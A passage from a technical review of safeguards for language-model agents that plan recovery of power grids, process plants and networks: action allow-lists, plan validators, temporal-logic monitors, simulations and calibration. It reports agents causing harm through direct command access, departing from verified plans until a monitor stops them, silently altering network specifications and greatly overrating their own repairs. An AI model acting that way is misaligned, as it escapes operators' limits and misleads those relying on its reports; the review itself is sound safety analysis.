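The list of permitted actions excludes deleting a database. Each action has a specified target and a defined way for the software to repeat, reverse or offset it. Only a small trusted program, the microkernel, can change the running system. It checks that the agent has permission for the action, that the target belongs to the group of services affected by the fault, that no other repair is using the same service, and that the preconditions still hold when the action is about to run. Ordinary code works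 out the affected group from records of which service calls which.

Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

| Share of incidents in which the agent did harm | Simulated (100 per design) | Running test application |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to commands | 77% | 90% of 30 |
| Seven typed actions | 24% | 0% of 30 |
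| Seven typed actions and a second model as reviewer | 4% | 0% of 50 |

The simulated results are less reliable than they look because Bindschaedler tuned the simulation's estimate of harm to the agents' behaviour. The results on the running application are better evidence, though no harm in 50 incidents is still compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 7%. The 24% is still informative because all of those harmful repairs used an approved type of action, so the harm came from choosing the wrong one or applying it in the wrong place.

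The microkernel took only 0.1 seconds, but the language models took 13, which slowed recovery from 10 seconds to 23 for services that restart quickly by themselves. The system's reliance on call records is a more serious weakness. When it kept only half of the records, it could detect only 46% of the links between services, so the microkernel would enforce a boundary around too few services.

Commands to physical plants need limits on the size and speed of changes, as well as on their type. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts a real industrial air-handling system of the kind used for dry rooms. For every command, fixed code first checks that the setting is on the list for that run, then that the value is within its permitted range, and then that no person has changed the plant recently. It then checks the size of the step, the total change over the hour, and the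 time since the last change. The check for recent human changes is worth copying in any control room because it keeps software from overwriting what a technician has just set by hand.

A well-formed command can still be a bad one. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write control programs for simulated plants and measured how often a program passed a basic check of its format and connections but then failed its task or acted unsafely. GPT-5.5, working alone, completed 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones.

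### Preconditions and a plan validator

A plan validator is software that steps through a plan's actions before anyone carries them out. For each action, it needs the preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and the effects, which describe how the action changes the state. *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the usual definitions, in which a plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that starts from a state *s*₀ and passes through the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ.

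- The plan is executable if each state *s*ᵢ₋₁ satisfies the preconditions of the next action, *a*ᵢ.
- It achieves the goal if the last state, *s*ₙ, satisfies the goal.
- It is safe if the whole series of states satisfies the safety constraints.

The L4 rule becomes one of the preconditions of closing S9:

- **Action:** close S9
- **Preconditions:** S9 is open, and no permit is open on L4
- **Effects:** S9 is closed, and L4 is energised

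The validator can now examine the original draft, "close S7, then S9". It treats the L4 permit as open because the state record lists the line as occupied. Checking whether substation B has room for the load requires a separate calculation.

| Step | State before the step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close S7 | S7 open, no permit on F1 | met | F1 has supply |
| 2. Close S9 | S9 open, permit open on L4 | not met: permit on L4 | plan rejected |

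The rejection should name the step, the condition and the evidence, for example "step 2, close S9: permit open on L4 according to the control-room tag of 09:10". The planner can then submit a revised draft that closes S7 and leaves S9 open.

If the goal is to supply both feeders, that revised draft does not reach it while the crew is still on the line. A validator that could only pass or fail plans would reject the draft along with the dangerous one. The checker in *SafeInferCom* (2026), also written for robots, instead classifies each plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. Recovery planners need the middle category more than robots do, because restoring F1 and leaving F2 for later is often the best plan available.

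Validators take little code to build and little compute to run. The one in *SAGE* (2026), for a simulated household robot, has about 250 hand-written lines, never calls a language model, and runs in time proportional to the length of the plan. Even so, developers of grid planners have been slow to adopt them. *PowerDAG* (2026) lists six earlier assistants for grid analysis, including *GridMind*, and finds that none explicitly enforces the order required by dependencies between steps.

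The main weakness is that *SafeInferCom* assumes the software knows the complete state and that every action has exactly its listed effects. During an outage, either assumption can fail, since a sensor may be stuck or a switch may not move. A control room can reduce the risk by treating an unknown precondition as unmet and by comparing the actual state with the predicted one after every step. He et al. include the second check and stop the run if a tool's result contradicts the tool's description, because everything the verifier concluded from that description is then in doubt.

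### Rules about the whole sequence

The precondition applies only to closing S9, but voltage can reach L4 in other ways. A draft might include starting a local generator connected to F2 without closing S9, so the validator would never check the precondition. Someone might also open a new permit on L4 after S9 has closed, which would put a crew on a live line without any further switching.

Temporal logic expresses rules about the whole series of states. Linear temporal logic, the most common form, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. **G** means "in every state from now on", **F** means "in some later state", and *p* **U** *q* means that *p* holds until *q* becomes true. The L4 rule reads:

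**G** (permit open on L4 → L4 not energised)

In other words, L4 is never energised while the permit is open. The formula does not mention S9, so it also covers the generator and the new permit, provided that the network model includes everything that can energise L4. The original draft fails this test too, because after step 2 the permit is open and L4 is energised.

To test a plan, software turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the states in order and determines whether the sequence satisfies the rule. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a program called Spot for this, and a logic solver, Z3, for rules about single actions. Checking one fixed sequence takes a single pass. Real recovery plans have branches, such as "if the supervisor confirms, close S9; otherwise leave it open", and the software must check that the rule holds on every branch. Model checking does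 this by exploring all the states that the plan can reach.

A plan with branches can also lead to a situation with no next step. To check for this, He and colleagues require the branch conditions to cover every possible case. For example, a draft might include steps for when the supervisor reports "clear" and "not clear", but none for when the supervisor doesn't answer the phone. That draft fails the check, so the gap is found before anyone faces it during an outage.

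Small choices in a formula can change its meaning. In the standard definition of **U** ("until"), the second part must eventually come true. If "S9 stays open until the supervisor confirms" is written with **U**, a plan that leaves S9 open all night because nobody answered violates the rule, even though the control room wants S9 to stay open in that case. Comparable airline rules by He and colleagues look backwards, requiring every cancellation to follow a check of the same reservation that showed no flight had been flown. For L4, every closing of S9 must follow a confirmation that names L4 and reports the crew clear. A confirmation for another line would not count, and a plan that never closes S9 satisfies the rule.

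### Rejecting a draft and repairing it

Most recent systems return a checker's objections to the model and ask for a new draft, because a rejection alone would leave the operator with nothing to act on. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University described this arrangement in 2024 and called it LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes plans, external critics test them, and the critics' objections go into the next prompt. Any guarantee about the final plan comes from the critics that apply formal rules.

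When a check rejects a plan, it has to identify the specific fault. In a navigation task by Xu and colleagues, the software marks the faulty move and the rule it breaks, which requires the driver to visit city A before city B. Bindschaedler's microkernel returns a code identifying the service that lay outside the permitted group, and the planner has up to three attempts. Xu and colleagues have the model rewrite the whole plan each time. They argue that if steps are approved one at a time, a series of permitted steps can lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached without breaking a rule. The same could happen on a power network if early steps used up capacity that the hospital needed later.

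A repair can also break something that worked before. *SemaPLC* (2026), which writes control programs for industrial equipment, discards all earlier test results whenever the program changes and accepts a version only on evidence logged for that version. A recovery planner should do the same, because changing the position of one step changes the starting state for every later step.

He and colleagues give the best account of how much each part of such a system contributes. Their planner writes a branching plan, which the program verifier Dafny checks against the rules, and the planner can retry up to eight times. A monitor then checks each action again just before it runs. They added these parts one at a time for GPT-5.4-mini on the 50 airline tasks.

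| Design | Tasks without a violation | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 64% | 29 | 34% |
| Plan written first, unverified | 74% | 13 | 44% |
| Plan verified | 80% | 10 | 46% |
| Verified plan built from ready-made procedures | 80% | 12 | 50% |
| The same, with a monitor on every action | 100% | 0 | 60% |

Ten or more violations remained after plan verification, because the model carrying out the plan sometimes departed from it and some plans never passed every check. The monitor stopped these, which is another reason for a control room to repeat its checks just before each step.

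With ready-made procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the retries, compared with 38 of 60 when the model wrote everything from scratch. Operators already have such procedures in their playbooks. Plans assembled from reviewed procedures will probably pass more checks than plans in which the model invents each switching step.

The 100% means only that no action broke the 24 formulas that He and colleagues wrote for the airline, which are the same ones the monitor enforces. It doesn't show that the work got done. On a set of long office-style computer tasks, all four models had no violations, but they completed only 9% to 19% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of them without any checks, though more than half of those completions broke a rule. Xu and colleagues say their loop guarantees that any plan it returns meets the rules, but it may return none. During an outage,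 the loop therefore needs a deadline as well as a retry limit, and the fallback has to be ready when time runs out.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A checker applies rules written as formulas, so its guarantee depends on how accurately those formulas translate the original text. An operator may have thousands of pages of manuals and procedures, and translating them by hand takes specialists, so many groups have language models do it.

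Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into logical formulas, five times each. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on the first attempt 83% of the time, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, 63%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones should do better, but the errors here show that difficulty did not depend on length. One of the worst results came from a short rule that permits a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were right, and four of the six models never got it right in five attempts.

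The typical mistake carries over directly to L4. Take the rule "S9 may be closed, except while a permit is open on L4". A model that makes this mistake writes:

**G** (no permit open on L4 → closing S9 allowed)

The formula looks reasonable, but it only covers the time when there is no permit. Logic counts an "if … then" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so while the crew is at work the formula is true whatever happens to S9. A checker with this rule would accept "close S7, then S9". The correct formula runs the other way:

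**G** (permit open on L4 → closing S9 not allowed)

A formula can also be well-formed and still mean the wrong thing. In *LTLGuard* (2026), the best setup with a small model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, produced well-formed formulas 92.8% of the time and correct ones 67.1% of the time. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, found that models identify individual facts well but often combine them wrongly. The older models in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) failed mostly by using conditions that were not in the vocabulary they had been given. If the L4 formula refers to a permit name that no record uses, and the software treats missing entries as false, the rule never applies. Software can easily prevent that error by refusing to load a rule that contains an unknown name. Newcomb and Ochoa also suggest giving the model the list of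 conditions in advance, though engineers would have to prepare it.

Expert review is the most direct remedy for the other errors. Xu and colleagues have an expert approve each formula before use, and the model tries again if the expert rejects it. This is manageable because each formula needs approval only once for a given set of rules. But the expert has to know both temporal logic and the plant, and few people do. *VeriPlan* (2025) therefore translates each formula back into plain language and asks the user whether it is accurate, so a shift engineer can take part. This helps less if the translation repeats the original misreading, because the engineer then approves a sentence that does not match the formula.

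Comparing several translations can expose errors that a single reader would miss. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses several model-based translators to produce formulas for the same text, turns the formulas into automata, and computes sequences of events on which the automata disagree. A judging step compares those sequences with the text, and the translators revise their formulas. For L4, the sequence might be "permit open, S9 closes", which the wrong formula accepts and the correct one rejects. An engineer can judge that sequence without reading any logic.

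Saha and colleagues also show that real rules are harder to translate than the usual test material. Four translators agreed in meaning on 86.7% of the requirements in a common test set, which average nine words, but on only 25.0% of Virginia's driving laws, which average 273 words. After the revisions, the formulas for 89 of 106 laws met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Agreement between translators is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. When four of six models never translate an exception correctly, several translators may settle on the same wrong formula, and comparing their formulas would not reveal the error.

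Tests with known answers can catch a mistranslated rule even when the translators agree. Engineers can keep a set of plans that a rule must accept or reject, and rerun these tests whenever someone changes the rule. The set should include the draft that closes S9 onto the L4 crew, which would expose the reversed formula at once. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) uses test suites in a similar way for computer programs, alongside human review of the translated material. It warns against calling the result end-to-end verification, because the proof does not cover the translation. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, but operators can draw many from near misses and past accidents.

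A rule that nobody wrote down is harder to find than one written incorrectly. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks, the largest of which had 41 formulas. After a later audit, they still had to correct some rules and add others. A plant's manuals are far longer than an airline's cancellation policy, and some important rules exist only as the habits of experienced staff.

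The feeder incident has a gap of this kind. Suppose the supervisor confirms that the crew is clear and the control room closes the L4 permit. The checker has only the permit rule, so it now accepts "close S7, then S9", the draft it rejected a few minutes earlier. That result is correct under the permit rule, but the checker would accept the draft no matter how much load the two switches put on substation B.

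## What can a simulation show before anyone acts?

Adding up the loads is enough to reject the plan "close S7, then S9". Substation B's transformer already carries 11 MW. Closing S7 would add feeder F1's 8 MW, and closing S9 would add F2's 6 MW. The total would be 25 MW on a transformer rated for 22 MW.

A simulation calculates what the system would do if staff carried out the plan. Unlike a plan validator, it derives the effects of each action from a model of the equipment, so it can reveal effects that nobody listed in advance, such as low voltage at the far end of a feeder.

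Planners usually run the simulator in the same reject-and-revise loop as a rule checker. Software carries out the model's draft on a copy of the system, compares each resulting state with the operating limits, and reports any violations to the model. For the feeders, the first report might read "transformer B after step 2: 25 MW, limit 22 MW". The simplest revision, closing only S7, puts 19 MW on the transformer and passes the check, but it could still overload the transformer as soon as the switch closes.

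### Load that comes back larger

The 19 MW figure applies to the steady state, after the network has settled. Normally, heaters, fridges and pumps switch on and off at different times, so only some of them draw power at any moment. After a long outage, they all start together. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes two phases of this effect, known as cold load pickup. Motors and transformers draw a surge of current for the first few seconds. Heating and cooling equipment then keeps demand high for minutes to hours, at first up to several times the normal level.

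Suppose F1 and F2 come back at 1.5 times their normal load, although this factor is uncertain. Substation B's own 11 MW load does not rise because it never lost supply.

| Step | MW right after switching | MW after settling | Limit of 22 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close S7 and S9 | 11 + 21 = 32 | 25 | broken throughout |
| Close S7 only, supplying all of F1 | 11 + 12 = 23 | 19 | broken at first |
| Open S8, then close S7, supplying only the hospital section | 11 + 4.5 = 15.5 | 14 | kept |
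| Close S8 later, adding the residential section | 14 + 7.5 = 21.5 | 19 | kept |

Restoring the hospital first therefore keeps the transformer within its rating if staff wait before closing S8. If they close it immediately, the hospital section still draws 4.5 MW and the total is 23 MW again.

To work out how long to wait, the simulator needs a model of how the extra demand fades. In *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* (2025), a reconnected load draws 1 + β₁ times its normal demand in the first time step, 1 + β₂ times in the second, 1 + β₃ times in the third, and its normal demand after that. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the hospital section would draw 4.5, 3.9, 3.3 and finally 3 MW. The residential section needs 7.5 MW at first, so the hospital section's demand must fall to 3.5 MW or less before staff close S8. That happens in the third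 step, when the total would be 21.8 MW. Waiting one more step would reduce the total to 21.5 MW.

Waiting leaves homes without heat, and a simulation can estimate how long they can stand it. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) treats each house as a body that cools towards the outdoor temperature. The time until it reaches a minimum acceptable temperature is

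*d* = τ · ln[(θ₀ − θₐ) / (θₘ − θₐ)]

where θ₀ is the indoor temperature at the start, θₐ the temperature outside, θₘ the minimum, and τ a measure in hours of how slowly the house loses heat. A house at 20 °C with τ = 40 hours, on a night of −10 °C, takes about 12 hours to cool to 12 °C. Compared with that, half an hour's delay to protect the transformer is cheap.

An engineer might reasonably accept 23 MW for ten minutes, since many transformers tolerate a modest overload for a short time. But someone who knows the transformer should set that higher limit and its duration in advance, so that the planner can't relax a limit just because its plan has failed.

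The draft now reads "open S8, close S7, wait for the load to settle, close S8, keep S9 open". S9 must stay open even after the L4 crew is clear, because F2 would bring the settled load back to 25 MW.

### Power grids and the right solver

Adding up the megawatts works for a single transformer. In a larger network, power divides among many lines and each switching step changes the voltage everywhere, so engineers use a power-flow calculation. It finds the voltages and line flows at which the power entering each node equals the power leaving it.

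Language models do this calculation badly on their own. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* tested GPT-5.5 without tools on standard test networks, and its average error in the flow on each line was 3 MW with 14 nodes and 99 MW with 118. When three recent models, including GPT-5.5, passed the same task to an ordinary solver, the error was about 0.0025 MW or less. Newer models may calculate better unaided, but there is little reason to rely on that when a reliable solver is available. The tutorial sensibly proposes reporting a number only if a trusted tool has produced it and the result has passed an explicit check.

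The tutorial also tests GridDebugAgent, which uses the older GPT-4o to repair a failing network. The agent reads the network's state, changes something such as a generator setting, load or switch, and reruns the power flow. It repeats this until no limit is broken or 50 rounds have passed. For comparison, the same model made a single proposal without a simulator. Each network had 13 cases, including one undamaged base case.

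| Network | Repaired with simulation | Repaired by one untested proposal | Broken limits before and after, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48, then 8 |
| 30 nodes | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128, then 67 |
| 57 nodes | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321, then 162 |

GridDebugAgent repaired 17 of 39 cases, against 3 of 39 without simulation. Part of the gain may come from having many attempts instead of one, and the test cannot separate that effect from the effect of simulation. The drop in success on larger networks is more worrying for operators. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest network to 42.5 on the largest, which has 57 nodes and is still far smaller than a real regional grid.

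*Grid-Agent* reports much higher scores. One agent plans, a second applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network, and a third runs the power flow and resets the copy if the plan made things worse. Undoing a step on live equipment would be harder. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, resolved every case on networks of up to 69 nodes, some with 29 broken limits at once. The two smallest models resolved 63% and 44% of cases. The fastest model averaged under 6 seconds and the slower ones over 16.

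The two sets of results are hard to compare because the cases and the permitted actions differ. For example, *Grid-Agent* is allowed to place a battery at a node of its choice, which takes no time in a simulator but during an outage would require a mobile battery and a crew to connect it. *Grid-Agent* has also not been compared with conventional optimisation software, which many grid operators would try first, so its scores show that the loop works but not whether it works better than that software.

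A simulation can compare only the plans it is given. In the planner by Chowdhury and Li, code first ranks the possible actions and passes a shortlist to the language model, which builds several plans from it. The software then simulates each plan on a cloned network. The ranking involves no power flow. It uses the score

*S* = 0.40 · (load restored now × its priority) + 0.25 · (further load brought within reach) + 0.35 · (1 for a critical load, otherwise 0)

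The first two terms are amounts of power, and the third, for critical loads, is either 0 or 1. With loads in megawatts and equal priority weights, the 5 MW residential section would score 2.0 and the 3 MW hospital section 1.55. The critical-load term is too small to put the hospital first, so operators would have to give the hospital a higher priority weight. If the shortlist left the hospital out, later simulation could not recover the better plan.

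A simulation also has to model the right network. *GridMind*, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, analyses networks instead of repairing them, and takes every number from a solver. Six language models each had to find the five most critical lines in a 118-node network and the worst overload that losing a line would cause. Five gave the same lines and an overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini gave 165% and listed one different line. All six used the same solver, so the difference probably came from how GPT-5 Mini set up the study or read its results.

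In one of *GridMind*'s sample logs, the solver reported success and no broken limits, although the network's load was 4,242 MW and its generation only 3,868 MW. The agent flagged the mismatch and advised the user to check the load figures. Convergence means that the solver found a solution for the case it received, which may not be the case the operator intended.

This risk is greater when the language model writes the simulation code itself. *PFAgent* (2026) warns that general-purpose models silently alter network specifications even in simple load-flow studies. If a model entered 25 MW as the rating of transformer B, the original draft would pass the steady-state check. A control room can prevent this by loading the network from its own controlled files and letting the model choose only the switching steps.

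### A process plant and its twin

A chemical reactor takes minutes or hours to respond to a command, so its simulator has to follow temperatures and levels over time. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a planner that simulates faults in process plants this way. Given the kind of fault, it works out how to keep the plant running safely.

A graph stores the planner's knowledge of the plant. It links each valve, pump and tank to its function, the plant's operating states and the conditions for moving between them, the equations that describe the process, and known faults and their symptoms. Software runs prepared queries on this graph and puts the relevant part into the prompt. Six agents then share the work, and only the second and third depend on a language model.

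1. The monitoring agent compares measurements with fault-free operation and reports a fault.
2. The planning agent picks a low-risk path from the faulty state to a workable one.
3. The action agent turns that path into commands, such as opening a valve to 30%.
4. The simulation agent tries the commands on the digital twin with the fault present.
5. The validation agent applies fixed rules to the simulated result. They cover interlocks, operating limits, the time to recover, overshoot, and how fast valves and pumps may move.
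6. The reprompting agent turns each failed check into an instruction for the next attempt. It normally uses prepared text, but a language model can write the instruction when no prepared text fits.

If nothing passes in the time allowed, a separate safety system takes over and runs a fail-safe procedure. The model therefore cannot send a command to the plant until fixed code approves the simulated result.

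Vyas and colleagues tested the planner on two simulated plants, using two small OpenAI models chosen for speed and low cost. Both models are old as of late 2026.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module: successful runs | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Mixing module: average time | 32.7 s | 40.7 s |
| Stirred reactor: successful runs | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Stirred reactor: average time | 51.9 s | 43.3 s |

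The mixing module simulates a laboratory unit in Hamburg in which three tanks fill and then empty into a fourth. Its pumps and valves are either on or off. The five faults were a clogged pipe, a leak, a weakened pump, a failed pump and a faulty sensor, with ten runs of each. The other ten runs appear to have been fault-free. If so, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with faults and GPT-4o-mini in 41, though 50 runs per model is still a small sample.

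GPT-4o-mini's failures came from two faults. With the weakened pump, it switched on every device the recovery path needed, but also the main pump, which the path was meant to avoid. Of its 184 activations in those runs, 71 had this error. With the faulty sensor, it sometimes sent liquid through the bypass although the normal route still worked. It never left out a device it needed. On a power network, extra actions could be more dangerous than missing ones, since closing S9 would be an extra action. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action agent to the devices on the chosen path, which would rule out the extra pump.

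In the stirred reactor, ordinary controllers hold the temperature, liquid level and inflow at set values, and the model proposes new values after a fault. When deposits reduced the cooling, for example, the solution was to let in less material, which kept the reactor at a safe temperature but reduced its output. GPT-4.1-mini failed two of the ten runs with this fault, meaning that none of its proposals passed within five retries, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini failed only one. The fallback took over after each failure, so the plant may well have kept running.

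Retries fixed some errors but not others. With the cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and none of its runs that needed a correction recovered. On the mixing module, corrections rescued every run that needed them for three of the faults, but only 44% with the weakened pump and 33% with the faulty sensor. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can fix a one-off mistake but not a misunderstanding of the fault. When several drafts in a row fail the same check, operators may therefore do better to call an engineer than to use up the remaining retries.

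Each model call took only two to three seconds. Queries, simulation, checks and retries account for most of the rest of the half minute. That is fast enough for a tank that fills slowly but too slow for a process that needs a response in milliseconds, which has to rely on automatic protection.

An earlier version of the planner shows that the design and the code can differ on what happens after the last retry fails. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, tested it on one clogged pipe in a similar mixing module. GPT-4o chose all 15 expected actions correctly when given a plain-text description of the plant, and 12 when given the plant model as program code. In the design diagram, the planner hands over to a safety system when no action passes validation. In the algorithm used for the test, however, the last action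 went to the simulated plant even though it had failed validation. This did no harm in a simulation, but anyone who buys such a planner should check the code for this case rather than rely on the diagram.

### Rehearsing a cyber recovery

A computer network is easier to copy than a reactor, because the copy can run much of the same software. Engineers call this kind of copy an emulation, whereas a simulation uses a simplified model. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, use both for recovery from cyberattacks. A simulation of how the attack might spread helps the planner decide which server to recover first. The planner then tries its recovery commands on an emulated copy of that server and discards any that don't run.

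On a test network of five servers, the planner recovered fully in about 90% of runs, while leading general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%. An earlier method that also uses a language model to look several steps ahead, but doesn't test its commands in a twin, recovered in 50% to 65% of runs. This comparison is more informative and suggests that the testing itself helps. The planner's recovery commands ran 15.1% faster on average than those of the leading models, but this excludes the time for planning, running the models and testing in the twin.

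That time can be long. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, measured it on a larger network of 33 components. Their planner infers from alerts what the attacker did, then replays that attack in the digital twin. If the effects differ from those in the real alerts and logs, the model revises its account once. In one scenario, the share of attempts that identified the step where the attacker gained administrator rights rose from 15% to 65% as a result. The planner then chooses a machine, proposes two actions for it and tests the commands for each in the twin. It carries out the action with the shortest estimated recovery time, or neither if both fail.

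| Attack scenario | Success with twin | Best general model | Planning time with twin | Fastest general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 77 minutes |

Running the chosen commands took less than two and a half minutes on average. An hour and a half of planning is tolerable in a recovery that lasts weeks, if someone has already contained the attack, but it is far too long for a hospital without power.

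Both cyber planners were scored in the same twin where they had rehearsed, so the scores can't show how the twin differs from a real network. In the novice scenario on the larger network, the planner identified only half of the attacker's actions, yet its recovery score was the highest of the three. A recovery can evidently pass in the twin without a complete account of the attack, while on a real network an intruder's second way in might still be open.

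### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation tests a plan only against what its builders included. A power-flow model does not represent people, so on an evening of low demand, closing S9 would pass the simulation even if the crew were still on L4. The permit check is still necessary however good the simulator is. The power-flow model in *FLARE* also assumes that the three phases of the supply are balanced and leaves out short-circuit checks. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary therefore say their results support evaluation but not autonomous operation.

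A simulation can underestimate the load if it leaves out customers' own generators, such as rooftop solar panels, which reconnect only some time after the supply returns. *Situationally Aware Rolling Horizon Multi-Tier Load Restoration Considering Behind-The-Meter DER* (Shi, Zheng and Wang, 2025) includes them. Suppose the residential section normally uses 6 MW, of which its panels provide 1 MW. The control room's records show 5 MW, but when staff close S8 the homes will draw 1.5 times 6, or 9 MW. The transformer would then carry 23 MW instead of the 21.5 MW calculated from the records.

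Faults are harder to include, because engineers have to describe each one before the twin can test a response to it. Vyas and colleagues point out that a twin cannot simulate a truly new fault. A wrong diagnosis causes a similar problem. If the twin simulates a stuck valve but the real valve is leaking, it will show a good recovery from the wrong fault. Gao, Li and Hammar report the same weakness for cyberattacks, where a wrong guess about the attacker's methods makes the simulated spread of the attack wrong.

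A twin that was accurate when engineers built it can also become inaccurate as the plant changes. The rating of 22 MW for transformer B dates from an inspection in March. If one of the transformer's cooling fans has failed since then, the safe limit is lower, and every calculation in the example uses the wrong number. The tests by Vyas and colleagues could hardly show this effect, because the plant was itself a computer simulation.

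Sensor errors enter a simulation through its starting values. In *FLARE*, the software guard that blocked dangerous switching calculated power flows from the true state of the simulated network, which operators of a real network don't know. Its record of catching dangerous actions is therefore probably better than a real guard could achieve. The models could also consult a second simulator, which relied on the same incomplete and sometimes wrong reports as they did. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary removed it, no model's average score worsened by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That simulator gave only coarse answers, but the result still suggests that simulating from poor data may add very little.

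Vyas and colleagues suggest three responses to such errors but have not tested them. The responses can be tried on the staged plan for F1.

- **Robust envelopes** are limits with a margin for error. If the control room allows only 20 MW on a 22 MW transformer, the hospital step still passes at 15.5 MW, but the residential step fails at 21.5.
- **Interval bounds** replace a single reading with a range. If substation B's load could be anywhere from 11 to 14 MW, the hospital step peaks between 15.5 and 18.5 MW and is safe throughout. The residential step peaks between 21.5 and 24.5 MW, and passes only if the true load is 11.5 MW or less.
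- **Online calibration** corrects the model with new measurements while the plan is under way.

A margin or a range works only for quantities someone thought to include, and both can delay supply to customers who could safely have had it. Calibration can also pick up the effect of something nobody modelled, as long as it shows in a measurement. It requires a first step that is safe even if the model is somewhat wrong, such as restoring the hospital section. Right after staff close S7, the meter at substation B should show about 15.5 MW. If it shows 16.4 MW, and substation B's other customers still draw 11 MW, the hospital section is drawing 1.8 times its normal load instead of the expected 1.5. At that factor, the residential section would draw 9 MW and bring the transformer to 23 MW. Homes may rebound differently from a hospital, but until the control room has a better estimate, S8 should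 stay open unless substation B's own load falls by at least 1 MW.

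## How can a planner show what it does not know?

The staged plan for F1 assumes that customers draw 1.5 times their normal load when supply returns. If the planner writes only "close S8", the shift engineer cannot tell that the step depends on this rough estimate, so the step needs an uncertainty flag. The feeder incident involves three kinds of unknowns, and each needs a different remedy.

| What is uncertain | Example | What reduces the uncertainty |
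|---|---|---|
| The present state | whether the crew has left L4 | a phone call, a second sensor |
| The effect of an action | how much load returns when S7 closes | a simulation over a range of values, a small first step and a meter reading |
| The model's own reliability | whether the draft has misread the network | independent checks, a record of how often similar drafts were right |

A single score such as "80% confident" mixes all three. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing surroundings, and that the model cannot estimate this part by introspection.

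Separating two of these helps an agent decide when to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for how much the user's request left out. When the second number reached a threshold, fixed code made the agent ask a question instead of acting. Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. On the household tasks, a score that penalizes both missed and needless questions was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence number. The same rule would suit a control room, though the work there is very different, because low confidence in a switching step is a reason for caution, while a missing fact about the crew can be resolved by phone.

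### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest way to estimate a model's reliability is to ask for a probability with each answer. The numbers are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers the model rates at 80% turn out to be right. A common measure is the Brier score,

*B* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the stated probability for answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average.

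ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of Google's newest. Some questions had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On these the models mostly stated 25%, which is encouraging for operators because an unrecorded switch position is the same kind of fact.

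Models are much worse at judging whether they have completed a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models repair software in 100 tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
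| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |

The reviewers also rated failed repairs almost as highly as successful ones, so scaling down their estimates would not help an operator tell the two apart. The chance that a successful repair received a higher estimate than a failed one was 58% for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where random guessing would give 50%. Estimates that the models gave before seeing any repair separated the two slightly better, though the differences were too small to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible repair draws attention away from how hard the task is. A fluent recovery plan could well have the same effect.

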